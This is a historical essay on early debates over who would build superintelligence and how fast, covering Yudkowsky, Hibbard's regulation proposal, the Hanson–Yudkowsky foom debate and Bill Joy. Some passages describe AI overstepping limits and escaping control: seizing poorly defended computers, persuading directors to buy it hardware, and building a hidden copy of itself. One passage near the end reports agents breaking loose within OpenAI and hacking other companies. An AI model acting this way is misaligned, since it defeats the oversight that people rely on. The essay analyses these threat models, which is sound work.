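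In September 1999 Yudkowsky explained why talent mattered more to him than money or machines. Bryan Moss had argued on the Extropians list that the software needed for AI was as far beyond existing software as a quantum computer was beyond a desktop one. Yudkowsky agreed about the size of the gap, but thought AI would be much easier to speed up, because it took only a desktop computer, a compiler and a very good programmer. In 2003 he added a reason that applied to safety. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves, so a project could not hire ordinary programmers and give them a list of rules.

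Justin Corwin, who worked at the company Adaptive AI, doubted that a few people with no money could solve AI. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it, so Corwin, being baffled by AI, had no basis for estimating how many people it would take. The reply is fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's own preference for a small team.

When list members returned to the question in September 2005, Michael Wilson suggested that the first general AI might effectively be the work of "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out the instructions. He had tried to design an AI with other people and found that it didn't work, because the parts depended on one another too closely to divide among people who understood only their own. Corwin replied that he could not think of one person who had both invented the theory and completed the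 design of anything so complex. Even Google, he said, which seemed to be a simple idea from two graduate students, depended on a file system and a computing cluster that its founders had not designed, and these had shaped the company in ways they did not plan. He also thought that any individual would eventually get stuck or run out of ideas. He expected AI to need a whole culture of researchers, though not a large corporate division.

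### How much computing power?

Few people in these discussions thought hardware alone would produce AI, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians list worried that armies might already be able to build machines more learned than people for a few billion dollars. Samantha Atkins, a software developer on the list, replied that computers would need a new underlying technology to match the brain, and that the software would not "magically come together". She guessed that AI was at least two decades away, but wondered whether to shorten her estimate because the average guess for the arrival of basic nanotechnology had fallen in six months from more than twenty years away to about twelve.

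Faster computers help most with methods that replace understanding with trial and error, such as artificial evolution. A month later, Brian Atkins told another list member that the Institute should be "the least of your worries", because it had no plans to breed programs that way. He contrasted it with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who, he said, was just waiting for faster processors.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky argued that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because they might allow people to "brute-force" AI without knowing what they were doing, and nobody could produce safe goals that way. On this view, better hardware reduces the understanding needed to build a dangerous AI but not a safe one. Under the 1999 plan, by contrast, the Institute would have rented a supercomputer itself, so a faster one would have helped.

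### Companies and armies

Ben Goertzel was the Institute's best-known rival on SL4. He had developed an "AI Engine" at a company called Webmind and was now working on its successor, Novamente. In *New Novamente team members sought*, a message from February 2002, Goertzel described Novamente as a seed AI that would be capable of starting a hard takeoff once complete. He had a fairly complete mathematical design in a 300-page unpublished manuscript, but he lacked people to help build it and was "not terribly optimistic" about finding any.

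Goertzel therefore shared much of the Institute's picture of how AI would develop, but he was already building an AI. He also took the ethical problem seriously. In an essay on AI morality written that May, Goertzel (2002) expected machines to equal and probably surpass human intelligence "not too far in the future", and thought their morality would then become important. He opened a research conference in March 2008 with two joke slides, titled "What we expected in 2001" and "What we got".

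Peter Voss's Adaptive AI was another company on the list. In December 2002, Voss advertised for one or two people in Los Angeles to design training and tests for the company's general AI, with pay mostly in shares (*Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss 2002). Like the Institute, these companies were small and short of money.

In 2004 Corwin tried to explain to investors how such a company might make a profit. He expected AI to advance through plateaus, beginning with the intelligence of a simple animal. Businesses would use it for decisions that were too varied for ordinary software but did not require a human. As AI improved, it would take over more of these tasks, and this period would offer the best chance of ordinary profits. Corwin said he did not know how long the period would last. He also worried that governments might not let companies keep such a technology, that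 rivals might make the same breakthroughs, or that thieves might copy the software.

Yudkowsky thought Corwin's main mistake was to leave out recursive self-improvement. If AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, a company could enjoy "a nice little decade" of profits. But if the AI could improve itself, that decade would never happen. Business success could even trigger the takeoff, because an AI that earned a billion dollars might persuade the directors to buy it a new supercomputer.

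Yudkowsky also expected plateaus, as he had in 1998. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for a book that Goertzel was co-editing, divides the mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. It also discusses how an AI's ability might rise in steps as its hardware, efficiency and knowledge improve. Yudkowsky reminded Corwin that a graph of these steps doesn't show time. A plateau might last for years while people do the improving, but a self-improving AI might cross the next one in a moment. This explains how slow progress could suddenly become fast, but it doesn't predict when that would happen, because neither of them knew where the threshold was.

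An army might also build the first AI. Yudkowsky did not intend to work on weapons, but in June 2002 he reluctantly agreed with Stephen Reed, another member of the SL4 mailing list, that fighting would not in itself corrupt a Friendly AI. In *Military Friendly AI*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that a young AI sent to fight an unjust war should eventually recognize the mistake and recover. He worried more about the commanders, who might want a docile tool and cripple the AI's moral development when it began to question orders.

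He said the same could happen in a company. If the Institute sold AIs for targeting advertisements and one refused to promote cigarettes, he would refund the customer and hold "an enormous celebration". An ordinary company would probably treat the refusal as a fault and fix it. He concluded that any builder was dangerous if it answered to someone for whom the Singularity was not the top priority. This would rule out nearly every organization with enough money to build a large computer.

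### Bill Hibbard's case for regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to SL4 in May 2003, Hibbard (2003) predicted that wealthy organizations would build the most powerful AIs. He accepted that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs, and that many of them would want AI to benefit everyone. But he thought they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or that a government would seize the ideas. He expected the strongest AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

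Hibbard expected corporations to give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments to give theirs the goal of gaining political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force them to protect everyone's interests. He objected to *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard thought it dangerous to trust the good intentions of individuals instead. He added that the Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "valid" undefined, so a company could interpret them however it liked.

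Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a particular set of values could also give it a fair set that represented all of humanity, and that anyone who didn't know how would lose control of the AI and die with everybody else. He thought people who fought over an AI's values were therefore only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. Hibbard answered these objections on 11 May.

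| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals | An intelligent system also understands long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computer, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organizations will get the essential ones |
| There will be no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI | He had not said this |
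| It is easy to give an AI any morality one likes | He had not said this either |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | This will be hard, but officials already regulate nuclear power |
| People have conflicting interests in an AI's values, so there is something to vote on | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and a military one may kill many people |

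Yudkowsky worried about incompetence and Hibbard about selfishness. Both dangers could be real, since a company might choose a selfish goal and then fail to control the AI that pursues it. Yudkowsky's answer to the worry about selfishness was weak. He found it hard to believe that anyone who could master such a "high and beautiful sorcery" would use it for something "small and mean". This was a guess about the character of people who did not yet exist, and Hibbard had originally complained about exactly this kind of trust.

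Goertzel thought the main disagreement was about speed, since only a soft takeoff would leave time for regulation and careful review. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if the takeoff were very fast. But he thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them.

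He gave two reasons for expecting a long wait. The first was that researchers were making no real progress on connecting words to experience, such as getting a machine to know what a horse looks, sounds and smells like, which would require much faster computers. The second was that even an intelligent machine would need a great deal of experience to develop good judgment, just as humans need decades. He did not think anyone could keep such a machine secret for long, because somebody in a wealthy, open society would leak the news. The public would then be frightened and demand action. He thought regulating research in 2003 would be counterproductive because nothing yet came close to real intelligence.

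### A draft law

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make a safe Singularity more likely. On 29 May Hibbard proposed that any machine that could learn and perform at least *N* operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial goal. The machine would learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. He guessed that *N* might be 10^15, high enough to exempt most ordinary programs but low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. This was ten times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and a hundredth of Bostrom's upper estimate.

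The strict version would allow only a government project like the Manhattan Project to build machines above the limit, except for learning programs that inspectors had judged harmless. The less strict version would also license private projects, with inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard proposed to enforce the law through the chip industry, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit could contain a device that shut them down if someone linked too many together without a certificate. International treaties could provide for inspections in other countries.

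The scheme depended on AI needing a lot of hardware. Hibbard thought there was an "overwhelming probability" that it would first appear in a facility like the largest of the day, which performed 4 × 10^13 operations a second, rather than in somebody's garage. Such a facility would be easy to find because it would consume enormous resources and employ many people. He listed developments that could ruin the plan, such as Novamente reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. A law with a limit of 10^15 would not have applied to it. Brian Atkins had raised a related difficulty on the Extropians list when he asked whether, to police AI research, the government would "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in". His objection is strong if AI can run on an ordinary computer, but much weaker if Hibbard was right about the hardware.

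Yudkowsky objected to the goal itself, arguing that an AI that wanted to see signs of human happiness could satisfy that goal with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace the humans. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness comes from things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This does not answer the objection, because the AI could understand what makes people happy and still pursue only the signs it had learned to value.

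The argument about democracy became bitter. Samantha Atkins doubted that the public could handle such a subject, saying that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it did not understand how little it knew. Hibbard said that this contempt for ordinary people reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

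Hibbard also criticized the Institute's newer theory, Collective Volition. In December 2005, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the removal of the undefined terms but complained that the theory still discounted politics before the Singularity. The next May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react, and, if not, how it would get others to use its design. He had identified a gap in the Institute's strategy, because a safe design protects nobody if the organization that builds the first AI ignores it. James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, agreed that people had paid too little attention to regulation, and hoped that moderate rules would prevent calls for a complete ban.

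### The 2008 chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky set out his mature view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted by 2006 and published in 2008. It treats AI as both a possible catastrophe and a possible solution to other dangers. One of its examples of a badly chosen goal is Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build an AI that values human happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

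Yudkowsky discussed Hibbard's proposal next to a well-known story about an army experiment, in which researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because of how they had taken the photographs. Responding to the draft, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never suggested using networks like the army's. In the published chapter, Yudkowsky noted this objection and warned that the tank story might be apocryphal. Hibbard later wrote *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. According to the list of writings on his page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, in December 2012 he won the Institute's prize for the best paper on the safety of general AI and became one of its research associates.

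The chapter gives no date for AI. Yudkowsky is hardly more specific on his website, where he writes that technology should surpass human intelligence "very shortly", but only "on a historical scale". He adds that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. The early writings he has disowned include the targets of 2005 and 2008. He may not have replaced them because, as he argued in his 2004 reply to Corwin, someone who does not know how to build an AI cannot say how much work remains. By the same reasoning, nobody could safely assume that AI was still decades away.

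## The 2008 debate on whether one small team could pull ahead

By 2008 Yudkowsky had stopped naming dates for superintelligence, but he still expected a single project to build it and outpace the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. From 12 November 2008 they argued about it on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The posts make up much of a 700-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

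In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about how fast a self-improving AI would improve. In 2008 they argued about whether one project would pull far ahead of everyone else (local development) or many companies, researchers and users would advance together because they trade with and copy one another (distributed development). Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but Yudkowsky expected "foom", in which one AI takes weeks or hours to become "way the hell smarter than anything else around". That last phrase appears in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that compares the debate with later events.

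Whether a project pulls ahead depends on both its own speed and how much its rivals can copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles its own capacity every week. If the rest of the world barely grows, the project catches up with it in about 20 weeks. If everyone else copies most of the project's improvements and doubles every eight days, catching up takes about 160 weeks, or roughly three years. Growth is explosive in both cases, but the world has far more time to react in the second.

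### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began by observing that people use tools to improve other tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improve one another especially quickly. He thought such bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined the business plan of UberTool, a company that has found a very promising set of such tools. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own developers more productive. Eventually, it expects its costs to fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

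Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something as important as the invention of human brains or industry. He added that he would distrust a company that made such claims but talked about return on investment, because its managers would not be acting as if they believed their own claims.

Hanson's real example was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this for years and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because effective tools also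 need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart never claimed that his team could take over the world, and one failure cannot show that every such team would fail. But his example is a reason to be cautious about the argument that a team with tools that improve its tools will pull far ahead of everyone else, so Yudkowsky needed to explain why AI would be different.

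### When does one competitor win everything?

Hanson next listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, if early wins make later ones easier, or if the first to reach a valuable resource can seize it with little effort. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy one another, follow shared standards or depend on one another for supplies.

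Hanson also compared past transitions. One form of life eliminated every trace of any others on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much easier to copy. If that trend continued, the next great innovation would spread too.

Yudkowsky accepted all the factors and added several more. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart's team, had taken over the world. He also pointed out that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

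### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main historical example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but only humans build nuclear power plants. He thought better algorithms explained most of the difference. Evolution had selected human ancestors for skills such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of physics. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the example in a discussion of takeoff speeds, where Yudkowsky pointed out that there are no chimpanzees whose spaceships get 10% of the way to the Moon. If a modest change in a mind's design can make it so much more capable, one AI project might find such a change before anyone else.

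Hanson thought humans had made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge as a culture. On this view, chimpanzees lack libraries and schools as well as human brains, and an AI entering a world that already has libraries and schools would not get the same gain again.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up the case for gradual change, also objected that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful to an economy, so their uselessness reveals little about what engineers will build when they try to make useful machines. Yudkowsky replied that this gave no positive reason to expect smooth progress. I think Christiano's objection weakens the example without refuting it. A large jump is possible, but engineers may find and sell many intermediate designs before they reach it.

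Yudkowsky also argued that recursive self-improvement would be a new kind of process. For thousands of years, people have used gains from farming, science and computing to make further gains, but they have not been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. They also cannot read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. An AI might do all of this inside one project, so records of human economic growth could be a poor guide to its progress.

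Hanson distrusted new theories of this kind. He argued that people easily mistake a theory that explains past events for one that can predict new events, so forecasters should prefer ideas that have already made successful predictions. Economics had many such ideas, while Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement had not made any successful predictions. The rule is sensible for choosing between theories, but it offers little help if the event is unprecedented.

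### Could AIs trade what they learn?

Hanson expected useful knowledge to remain spread among many actors who would trade it. Yudkowsky thought such trade would be difficult for AIs. He had seen so many incompatible AI designs at conferences that he could hardly imagine two such systems exchanging what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design might form different concepts after seeing the same apple, and would then have to translate between them. He thought improvements to one AI's code would be similarly hard to sell to an AI with different code.

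Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many forms and then converge, as the car industry had done after experimenting with steam power. Companies adopt common standards because these make it easier to buy parts and share improvements. He therefore took the variety Yudkowsky saw to be a sign that AI was still young.

Their disagreement included several questions that evidence could help to settle. The positions below come from their statements between 2008 and 2013.

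| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI projects share improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Whether one project's methods soon improve its rivals' systems |
| How many insights are missing? | Many small ones and few large ones | About ten, perhaps only one or two important ones | Whether small teams make sudden, broad advances |
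| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Yes, a great deal | Much less, with the right design | Whether the most general systems can learn without human material |
| How important is computing power? | Very important | Less important than algorithms | Whether the best systems need enormous computers |
| Will self-improvement stay local? | Mostly not | Yes | Whether a project's lead keeps growing once AIs do its research |

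The last question matters most, but evidence about it may arrive late. If a project's AIs quickly became superintelligent, that would confirm Yudkowsky's forecast, but by then nobody could prepare.

### Hardware overhang

Whether one small team could pull ahead might also depend on when someone finds the software for human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from the hardware forecasts of Moravec, Vinge and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Shulman and Sandberg summed up as predicting human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually doubted that the software would follow cheap hardware so soon, and the paper considered what would happen if it came late.

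Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers struggled with the software, so when the software finally worked, there would already be enough hardware to run many copies of it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses its title as the term for this situation and contrasts it with one in which the software exists before the hardware is cheap.

For example, suppose an AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion today, and the price of computing halves every eighteen months.

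| When the software arrives | Copies that $1 billion of hardware can run | Hardware cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | $1 billion |
| In 15 years | About 1,000 | About $1 million |
| In 30 years | About 1 million | About $1,000 |

A late discovery of the AI software favors both small groups and sudden change. If the software is discovered today, only a government or a very rich company can run it, and on a fixed budget its owner must wait fifteen years to run a thousand copies. If it is discovered in thirty years, a student can run one copy at home, and the owner of $1 billion of computers can immediately put a million copies to work on improving it.

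Sandberg summarized the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and experiments that more researchers could not speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not match a thousand working for ten. He concluded that anyone optimistic about software should expect an early change that starts at roughly the speed of Moore's law, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth change.

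But if software improves through many small insights, as Hanson argued, increasingly capable AIs can use the spare hardware along the way, and none of them suddenly gains a stock of idle hardware. Sandberg's conclusion is convincing only if an important part of the software is missing until the end.

The example also assumes that developing an AI takes no more hardware than running it. Training a modern AI takes much more computation than running one copy. If training takes 10^26 operations and a copy needs 10^15 a second, a computer that performs 10^19 operations a second would finish the training in about four months and could then run 10,000 copies. There would be many copies even if the software came early, but they would belong to whoever owned the huge computer. This kind of overhang favors fast change but not small groups.

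Sandberg worried that a late breakthrough would leave little time to make the AIs docile and would reward projects that neglected safety to finish first. He considered slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to. Another possibility was to speed up brain emulation research, although emulations could have their own hardware overhang.

In 2008, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. By that estimate, a large overhang already existed, which helps explain why he took tiny projects so seriously.

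### The 2011 live debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's guide, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the discussion was about whether a "brain in a box in a basement" could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from a system capable of this, and that perhaps only one or two were important. He expected the people who found them to start the takeoff.

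Yudkowsky argued that humans outcompeted animals that had a head start of millions of years because the human brain's design lets people develop knowledge that other species cannot. Hanson asked the audience to imagine a group of humans with better-designed brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it could draw on the knowledge and institutions that society had built up over a million years.

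The forest example shows that accumulated knowledge is valuable, but it assumes the new minds cannot get that knowledge, whereas a company that builds an AI can give it a library. Hanson's argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory solves its problems, and for the relationships through which businesses cooperate.

After the debate, Hanson wrote that powerful new designs were rare and that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He cited IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a system that combined many small contributions. He had praised CYC in 2008 but now allowed that it might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form.

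### Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on returns

Two years later, Yudkowsky tried to turn the debate into a problem that economists could study. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and whether it can keep reinvesting the gains.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut it down.

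Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could stay safe because he understood how the atoms behaved and did not have to rely on past growth. Yudkowsky warned that AI need not behave like uranium, but he thought researchers should likewise study what produces growth instead of just extending old trends.

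The paper describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each improvement requires far more work than the last. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose gain is the natural logarithm of the work it does. With 1,000 units of work, the gain is about 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to its original work and tries again, the gain rises only to about 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

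In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the world's work, and the economy eventually doubles in size every one to twelve months. But for some time the rest of the world contributes more to AI research than any single AI can. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 for one AI. That AI can improve its own software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Anyone predicting local development must therefore show that one project can use its own results to speed up its research without most of the world's help, not just that AI research as a whole can do so.

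Yudkowsky also considered how well large groups solve problems. In his announcement, *New report* (Yudkowsky), he mentioned a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against a team made up of "the World". If thousands of people add little to the best individual, a single powerful mind might outdo a huge community. A commenter, however, asked whether an AI would first have to become smarter than the most effective group of humans, since that group would otherwise lead the work on improving AI. Chess is also a task that a group can hardly divide, whereas a chip industry can give thousands of people different parts to design.

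Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its expected returns so that historical evidence could count against them. He did not expect this to produce a date, and wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It played against itself on four of Google's AI chips and became superhuman in three days. It used one neural network instead of the earlier AlphaGo's two.

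Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. One laboratory had also pulled ahead without a market of specialist suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level, without even redesigning themselves. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress.

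Hanson replied that this was very little evidence, because he had always expected simple tools to do some narrow tasks extremely well. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example. He thought an economy needed complicated combinations of many such tools, and that finding one more did not mean it was the last.

Go is unusually suited to learning without human knowledge, since a computer can simulate the whole game and determine exactly who has won. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a computer game with hidden information, was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Yudkowsky's view about design and knowledge in one kind of task, but does not show whether the same approach would work across an economy. DeepMind was also not a small group in a basement, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that its lead might come partly from chips that others could not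 obtain.

### Language models and the latest readings

Both men had more reason to claim success after the arrival of large language models, which learn to predict text. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as broader than an animal at a similar stage of development, but with a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He also said that Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for many different tasks, whereas GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had predicted. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* accepts that such a prediction would count in Yudkowsky's favor, but finds no clear statement of it in the debate.

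The review considers five of the predictions relatively easy to judge, and it sides with Yudkowsky on two and Hanson on three. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss CYC and to expect AI before brain emulations. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, that systems could share what they learned, and that computing power would be very important. Most leading systems came to use one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement in language software could help with speech or images. Developers could also average the internal numbers of two related image generators and get a working generator.

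Yudkowsky attributes the use of enormous computers partly to researchers' limited understanding, so he does not take it as proof that intelligence requires them. He may be right, but the debate was about what people would actually build, and a forecast of that should allow for researchers' limitations. The small teams he expected in 2011 have not built the leading systems.

The result is less clear for accumulated knowledge. Developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's claim that human knowledge matters. But each developer can copy most of that text without joining a large network of trading partners, so needing this knowledge did not create the barrier to a single project that Hanson's argument seemed to require.

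By 2021 Yudkowsky's scenario no longer depended on a project in a basement. In one example, which he stressed was only an illustration, an AI inside DeepMind helps with ordinary experiments and then produces a better version of itself. The company gives it ten times as much computing power, and it eventually builds a hidden copy elsewhere on the Internet. This is still local development, since one project pulls ahead, but that project is part of a giant company.

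Christiano offered a way to test the gradualist alternative. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI suddenly killed everyone. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but its absence would not show that he was right until much later. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano had taken up the "gradualist torch", partly because Hanson's expectation that uploads would come first had become less plausible.

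Hanson has nevertheless kept his central objection. He later argued that large sudden advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful secrets that one project keeps for long, so a combination of all three is even rarer. He also thought owners who tested and monitored valuable AIs would probably notice if the AIs' values changed radically.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors have continued to emphasize how quickly AI can pass the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, again used Go as an example and argued that AI would not stop at human ability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update published in September for their book's first anniversary, described AI agents that had started breaking loose within OpenAI in May. The agents reached the Internet and later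 hacked other companies, and OpenAI did not give even a partial public account until the end of July. This is a reason to doubt that monitoring will always prevent trouble, but it does not show that OpenAI failed to notice for all that time, or that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

Forecasters still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported in November that the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, put the chance above 50%. They agreed that even Erdil's estimate was high enough to require a serious plan.

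## Reactions from outside the community, 2000–2011

Most people who heard about superintelligence in these years heard about it from Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who both published popular books about it around 1999. Kurzweil later predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would transcend biology by about 2045. The scientists and writers who responded mostly disputed the dates, the kind of machine or the believers' motives. They said much less about who would build superintelligence. Some were outsiders only in a loose sense. The novelist Charles Stross had taken part in the Extropians' discussions since the early 1990s, and Nick Szabo had written for *Extropy*.

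### Bill Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and came away worried. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) accepted the forecasters' dates but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do.

Joy had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010, until a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. He then thought it could continue for another thirty years and make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that it would then be only a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He expected the breakthrough that would make nanotechnology's assemblers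 possible within twenty years.

Joy had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and the software he knew was fragile. He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so the future would probably turn out worse than the enthusiasts imagined. He did not use this experience to question the 2030 date, although engineers who cannot make ordinary software reliable may need much longer than thirty years to write an intelligent program. Like Moravec, Joy had a trend line only for hardware.

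He expected companies to be the builders. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in their own laboratories, but businesses were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and they had strong reasons to continue. These newer technologies would not need rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge could misuse them. Their products could also copy themselves, which would let one accident or attack spread.

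Joy rejected escaping into space, because most people would stay behind, and Drexler's proposed nanotechnological shield, because it might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. The United States had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, and international treaties later banned biological and chemical weapons. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police. Inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, companies would have to reveal secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report one another.

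A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had used a similar fear of nanotechnology to argue for building AI as fast as possible. Both policies were based on the assumption that nanotechnology would arrive soon.

Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation and the Long Now Foundation, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will slowly merge with machines, but it does not address a sudden accident or attack. Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when futurists predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Their example shows that enthusiasts and alarmists can share a mistaken forecast, as Joy and Kurzweil might have done. It is a weaker reply to concerns about danger, because nuclear weapons were dangerous even though home reactors never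 arrived.

### The Stanford symposium

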